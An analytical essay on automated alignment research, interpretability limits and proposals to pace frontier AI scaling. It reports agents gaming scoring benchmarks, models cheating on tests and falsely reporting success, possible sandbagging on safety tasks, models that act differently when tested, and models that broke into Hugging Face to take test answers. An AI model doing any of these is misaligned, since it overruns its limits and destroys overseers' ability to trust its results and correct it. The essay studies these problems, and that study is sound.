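Anthropic has run larger experiments on a different kind of safety research, in which agents look for training methods that make models behave better. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a small version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. The agents had to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

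(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents had far more working time and could submit unlimited answers for scoring. Still, such a large gain at that price shows that human labour no longer limits every kind of safety research.

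The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the correct answers to the questions they found hardest by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right, which let them ignore the weak model. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

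The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was broader, covering ten faults such as deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Another copy of Claude checked their code for forbidden shortcuts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while human researchers received $150 an hour.

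The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so some fixes carry over between models. For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven.

On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, against 20% for the human proposals. These figures overstate the difference, because the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The people also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' results were the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault.

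Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and none was among the methods they reported. In most of the 39 cases, the agent trained the same model again to try for a higher score by chance. Less visibly, all ten of the best methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the faults. The study's check on general ability would reliably reject only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

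In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that model had received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus closed 72%. Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the released version's advantage could be larger in real use. Still, a weaker model helped align a stronger one, as a safety feedback loop would require.

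Few of these gains count as understanding, because the agents mostly took methods from the literature, varied them and kept what raised the score. The experiments are better evidence that AI can speed up trial and error in safety research than that it can speed up explanation. They weaken the argument's conclusion that danger must grow, but they are little evidence that people will understand the resulting models.

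### Results that are hard to check

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, their relative positions may not change. How much it speeds up each depends partly on how easily people can tell whether the work is good. Carlsmith's talk distinguishes three kinds of research. In the first, people only check whether a number went up. In the second, ordinary science, they judge experiments and predictions. In the third, conceptual research, there is no experiment or proof to check, so they have to think through an argument to decide whether it is right. Capability research contains a lot of the first kind, and safety research relies more on the other two.

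Four AISI researchers argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that automation could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent intends harm. Developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Current models show related faults. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts.

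Combining results is also difficult, even if each result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), but that all rest on the same assumption about how models behave. Suppose a reader treats the papers as independent and puts the chance of scheming at 0.1%. If the assumption is false, the papers are worthless and the chance of scheming goes back to 50%. Even a 10% chance that the assumption is false therefore raises the overall chance of scheming to about 5%. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

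Scientists usually correct mistakes by trying things and seeing what fails. Griffin argues that this works better for capability than for alignment. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can test it with pretend money, then with a real trading account, and can recover from a failure at either stage. Nobody can safely test an alignment method by releasing a superintelligent system and waiting to see whether it causes a catastrophe. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that capability research can ultimately be measured by revenue, which is objective, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

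Carlsmith is more hopeful. He suggests first automating the research that people can check by experiment or proof, then using the results to help automate conceptual research. He also notes that alignment researchers can repeat experiments quickly and change any part of the system they study, which biologists and psychologists cannot do. Capability research also requires judgement, because laboratories can't afford to test every idea at full scale.

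His plan still depends on good measures. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing the measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and groups this task with conceptual work when considering automation. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, urges safety researchers to build more benchmarks for automated research, as capability researchers already have. More benchmarks would help where the goal is clear, but they can't show whether a technique will keep working on a smarter model.

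Interpretability claims are in the middle for ease of checking. An agent that claims a group of neurons makes a model lie can switch the neurons off, and other researchers can repeat the test, so the claim is easier to check than a general assessment that a model is safe. But the agents that explained circuits failed most often at designing and running such tests. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once serious faults appear only in work that takes days, because each attempt to fix them will take longer.

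If models deliberately underperformed, all of this would be worse. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside, and most of the experiments don't cover it either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, relays a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Even if the underperformance were not deliberate, a company that relied on such a model would get less help with safety than the model's general capability suggests.

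### How much understanding is enough

Ruling out deception seems to require understanding a model completely. As Wiblin put it to Nanda, a team might understand 90% of a model, but the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%. A new model might also deceive in a way that looks nothing like the cases researchers have studied.

Nanda accepts this but rejects the aim. He favours the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most failures. He treats interpretability as one layer alongside behavioural tests, monitoring of written reasoning and other precautions. Amodei likewise writes that the race is not all-or-nothing, because every advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems.

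How well layered safeguards work depends on whether they miss the same deceptions. If three safeguards each miss one deception in five, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of deceptions get past all three. But if a tenth of deceptions defeat every safeguard, perhaps because the model recognises when people are watching, at least 10% get through no matter how well the safeguards handle the rest. An interpretability tool is therefore most valuable if it catches deceptions the other safeguards miss, and it can then add a good deal of protection even if it is less accurate than they are.

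The demand for complete understanding also makes most of the four-premise argument unnecessary. Nobody completely understands any current frontier model, so if safety required that, today's models would be unsafe even if capability stopped growing. Whether understanding keeps pace with capability matters only if partial understanding has some value. The fourth premise is more plausible in a weaker form, in which people need to understand a model better the more it could do. A gap in understanding that is tolerable in a customer-service chatbot might be unacceptable in an agent that runs a power grid. Audits would then have to meet a stricter standard with each generation, which would add to the 1.5-fold growth in difficulty.

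Another objection is that explaining a model is the wrong way to predict its behaviour. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues that advanced AI will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can predict what it does. If so, the most efficient way to find out how it behaves in an environment is to run it in that exact environment. The essay compares detailed interpretability to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion programme to simulate a brain from its parts, which it argues failed because brains allow no such shortcut.

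The first reply to the essay accepts that nobody can predict every action of a very capable AI, but points out that safety may depend on coarser facts. A person who knows roughly how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, but not its next move. Similarly, researchers might find that an AI checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently if it isn't, even if they can't predict anything else about it. The essay also accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions of limited scope, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether studying a network's details helps researchers find such models.

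Running a model is also a poor substitute for understanding it in the cases that matter most. Testers can't recreate every situation the model will meet, and they can't safely give it a real opportunity to cause a disaster. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rerunning the tests would not have shown how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. Researchers needed to understand only one fact about its internal activity to find that out.

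## Proposals to make scaling wait for understanding

If a developer's models improve faster than its ability to explain them, it can try to speed up research on understanding or scale more slowly. Nearly everyone in this debate wants more of that research, but they disagree about whether developers should wait for it before building the next large model.

### Scaling in order to study

Anthropic's original case for building frontier models was that safety researchers need them. Its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers working on weaker models may study the wrong faults. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) told US senators that the company wanted to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems. He expected AI's impact to rival that of the industrial revolution,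 perhaps starting within a decade.

Later events support part of this. Researchers couldn't study how a model behaves when it recognises a safety test until some model could recognise one, and that ability mattered a great deal in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

But this argument supports having a frontier model much more than it supports building the next one. Models that recognise tests already exist, and researchers can explain only a small part of what they do. Researchers have not yet fully explained even a network with 432 parameters. A company that stopped scaling tomorrow would have years of material to study. Scaling in order to study also gives competitors a reason to scale faster. Defenders can correctly answer that the next model may have faults no present model has, but this will be just as true of the model after that, so the argument never gives anyone a reason to stop.

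### Understanding or redesigning first

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, would rather change what developers build. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting in it. One part forms theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone in pursuit of them. It could help with research. It could also estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

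The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on these risks for over two decades, thinks nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe and wants governments to agree on a halt until somebody does. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) sets out a similar view on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the United States should therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

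Developers who wait may be overtaken by developers who don't. Lifland accepts this, which is why the plan depends on a deal. A redesign faces a similar difficulty, because companies will adopt it only if it is nearly as capable as what they have. OpenAI's readable sparse transformers needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones. Scientist AI may need far less than that, but nobody has built one at the frontier to find out. A system that only answers questions can also become part of an agent if a user keeps asking it which step would best achieve some aim and then takes that step.

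### The argument of "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a position between these two. He would let companies keep scaling, but in steps, each conditional on better understanding and monitoring. He gave his reasons in an essay, "An Alien Mind", on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The essay's central problem is generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. 新智元's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家*, a Chinese summary of the essay, describes two ways to teach a model good behaviour and explains why Pachocki trusts neither. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the model may not behave well in situations that training didn't cover. Or they can rely on the values a model picks up from its pretraining text, but these may not last when further training pushes the model hard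 to solve difficult problems.

An incident at OpenAI illustrates the weakness of rewards. Some of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the answers to a test from its database. But they obeyed OpenAI's instruction not to trick people into helping them. They had apparently learned a rule against deceiving people without learning that they shouldn't hack a company.

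Pachocki also sees OpenAI's main safeguard weakening, because models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he expects people's understanding of language models to remain limited for the near future. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and wants governments to coordinate. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also promises to hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Pachocki's main remaining argument for continuing is that defenders will need strong AI against attackers who have it.

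Pachocki's long-term answer is an automated AI researcher that would work on alignment. OpenAI hopes to have one by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that many safety experts are more worried about self-improving AI than confident that it will solve the problem. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI mustn't scare us", calls the plan circular because it would use a system that Pachocki admits nobody understands to solve the problem of not understanding it.

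The objection is good, but it is weaker for findings that people can check by experiment. Pachocki's own view of theory makes the circularity harder to avoid. He says there is no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without stronger AI. If he is right, developers who refused to scale until they had such a theory might wait a very long time.

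### Common limits

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data on 22 November, he proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. After reaching it, they would move on to the next limit and milestone. His only example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

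Pachocki chose loss because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whether people or AI systems found the improvement. That matters more if AI takes over the research. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of breakthroughs in pretraining methods could begin as early as 2027.

The proposal does not specify a first limit or a date. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not say that the first limit should be there. If it were, there would be little time to prepare, because OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the pace of 2026, though it would take almost three years at the slower pace before that. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that several OpenAI employees quickly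 said they were not making a specific proposal.

The milestone will be harder to settle than the limit because companies can measure loss to two decimal places but have no such scale for understanding. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean almost anything from a slightly better probe to a method that reliably catches deception. Zach Stein-Perlman objects, in a reply to Davidmanheim, that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. A developer under commercial pressure would then have a strong reason to accept a weak milestone. To prevent this, companies could agree in advance on a pass mark for finding planted faults in a test such as AuditBench, though a method that passes may not find faults that arise naturally.

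### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomes the data and wants to work on shared measures, because he thinks developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. Loss is useful for this because developers can use it to forecast a model's strength before reinforcement learning begins.

Loss also has an advantage over compute, the usual basis for such limits, because it falls when methods improve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. A compute cap at that level would not have stopped them.

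Kaplan nevertheless finds three drawbacks in a limit based on loss, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Developers can game it.** A company could change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays about as capable, which would cost it almost nothing.
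- **It could push research in a riskier direction.** If companies can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki's proposal to use "other measurements" alongside loss partly answers the point about reinforcement learning. How serious the gaming problem is depends on how much one trusts the companies. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could easily game it by deliberately worsening its score on a known dataset. Outside evaluators with access to the training process would make that harder to hide.

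Kaplan's worry about the direction of research is the most interesting of the three, because the two companies found different dangers. OpenAI found that better pretraining lets models reason more without writing anything down, which makes them harder to monitor. Anthropic found that flawed reinforcement learning trains models to misbehave. Limiting only one of these stages would push companies towards the other and its problems.

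Kaplan therefore wants developers to also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these cover far more of the risk than loss does, but each is harder to measure. Capability benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers. A model that recognises a test of its ability to evade monitoring might do badly on purpose. METR's figures for how much Anthropic's research progress had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If the agreed limit had been a doubling, those figures could have supported both a claim by Anthropic that it was nowhere near the limit and a critic's claim that it had already crossed it.

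### One limit for several companies

A common limit also requires companies to measure the same thing. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are currently comparable, because each company tests on its own data and in its own units.

The units of loss are the easier problem to fix. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If one company splits a text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, an equally good model that splits it into 320 has a loss of about 0.63. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first. Measuring loss per character instead would remove the difference. The OpenAI employees who replied to Davidmanheim were right that such adjustments are not hard.

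Differences in test data take more work to fix. Companies would need to use the same text, one that none of them had trained on. They could ask an independent body to write or collect new text and keep it secret, but the body would have to replace the text regularly and decide how much should be code, mathematics or ordinary prose. A company whose models are strong at code would prefer a test with little code, because the company would then reach the limit later.

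Each company could instead limit progress along its own curve, which would avoid the comparison. That would be easy to start with, but it would give the company with the best model a permanent lead, and the others might not agree to it.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei proposes a different kind of limit, based mainly on law and time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including how carefully they train models and how well they can look inside them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the plan's five principles:

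1. Developers have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the developers.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The government can block training that it considers too risky.

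The waiting period would slow the research feedback loop without requiring anyone to agree on a capability score. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, a developer released a model every 6 months and its auditors fell behind at the third one. If a 90-day wait stretched the interval to 9 months, and each model still advanced by the same amount, the auditors would fall behind at the fifth model. The wait would delay this by a few years, but the auditors would still fall behind unless their tools also began to improve faster.

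*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

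Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay in training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. One reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which can make up for much of the lost time. If its methods improve between 2.8-fold and tenfold a year, the range of two estimates discussed earlier, six weeks of progress will let the January run reach the same result with 11 to 23% less compute. For a run that would have taken three months, this recovers 10 to 21 of the 42 days. Other companies haven't stopped either, and if one of them reaches a dangerous capability first, the delay doesn't postpone it at all.

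The estimate is a fair measure of how much the delay slows the world down, but Anthropic also had the narrower aim of preventing the theft of its next model. If the extra weeks do that, they will have been worth much more than 2 or 3 days. However, better security doesn't help anyone understand the models, and Amodei does not say that Anthropic is waiting to explain anything about its current ones. So far, no company has announced a pause that will end only when it understands its models better.

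### What a pause buys

A pause improves understanding only if people use the time to study the models they have. Without new models, the best one gets no harder to explain while researchers' tools keep improving, so they can catch up. They would catch up faster if the company moved people and chips from capabilities research to safety. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is moving a significant number of its researchers this way. Even if understanding doesn't advance, a pause can give governments time to pass laws and companies time to fix their security.

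Whether capability stands still in the meantime depends on what the pause covers.

| What the rule limits | What a company can still do |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Scale reinforcement learning and find better methods |
| Compute in a single training run | Find better methods and train stronger models within the cap |
| Research use of a new model for 60 to 90 days | Continue its research with older models |
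| All AI research and development | Study its existing models, if the rule allows it |

Stein-Perlman's main objection to common limits is that companies would keep accumulating better methods while they waited. If they stopped all large training runs for a year but kept buying chips and running small experiments, available compute might grow fivefold and methods might improve between 2.8-fold and tenfold. The first model after the pause could then have 14 to 50 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Without the pause, the same increase would have come through several models, which researchers could have studied along the way. A rival or a foreign government might also steal the new methods and use them at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or make companies wait before they deploy a model, but compute caps would have the same problem unless they also covered experiments.

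Pachocki's scheme has an advantage over a single long pause, because small steps between limits would reduce the jump. But the limits would have to apply to models that companies use internally. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's data include three unreleased models, and that the one from November scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. A rule that applied only at release would have left Anthropic free to use the November model for its own research.

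Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long understanding will take. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. But he also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so without a deal they can't pause for longer than that and keep their lead. In 2025 he forecast that interpretability would become reliable at finding most problems between 2030 and 2035. On that forecast, a pause by American companies alone would be too short. AI systems that speed up interpretability could change this, but nobody has shown that they will.

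### Who would gain from the rules

Some critics think the companies that call for a slowdown mainly want to protect themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its own regulation to keep competitors out. A commentary from the Chinese site 虎嗅网 makes the same charge. It argues that audits and mandatory standards would write the leading companies' position into law, and that a developer who is behind and agrees to slow down will never catch up. It advises China to build its abilities in interpretability and verification without treating them as a reason to slow down.

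The charge applies more to some parts of these plans than others. Risk assessments and audits take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's, so they can protect companies that are already ahead. Lawmakers could remove much of this advantage by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. A common limit on capability has the opposite effect, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop while everyone else catches up. The commentary's claim that followers could never catch up is true only if every developer has to slow down by the same proportion.

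OpenAI and Anthropic would still influence where the limits fall and which milestones count, and they hold most of the data needed to challenge them. Both have published their loss curves, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to give several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data. Critics will be better able to judge the companies' motives if those organisations can publish results that the companies don't like.
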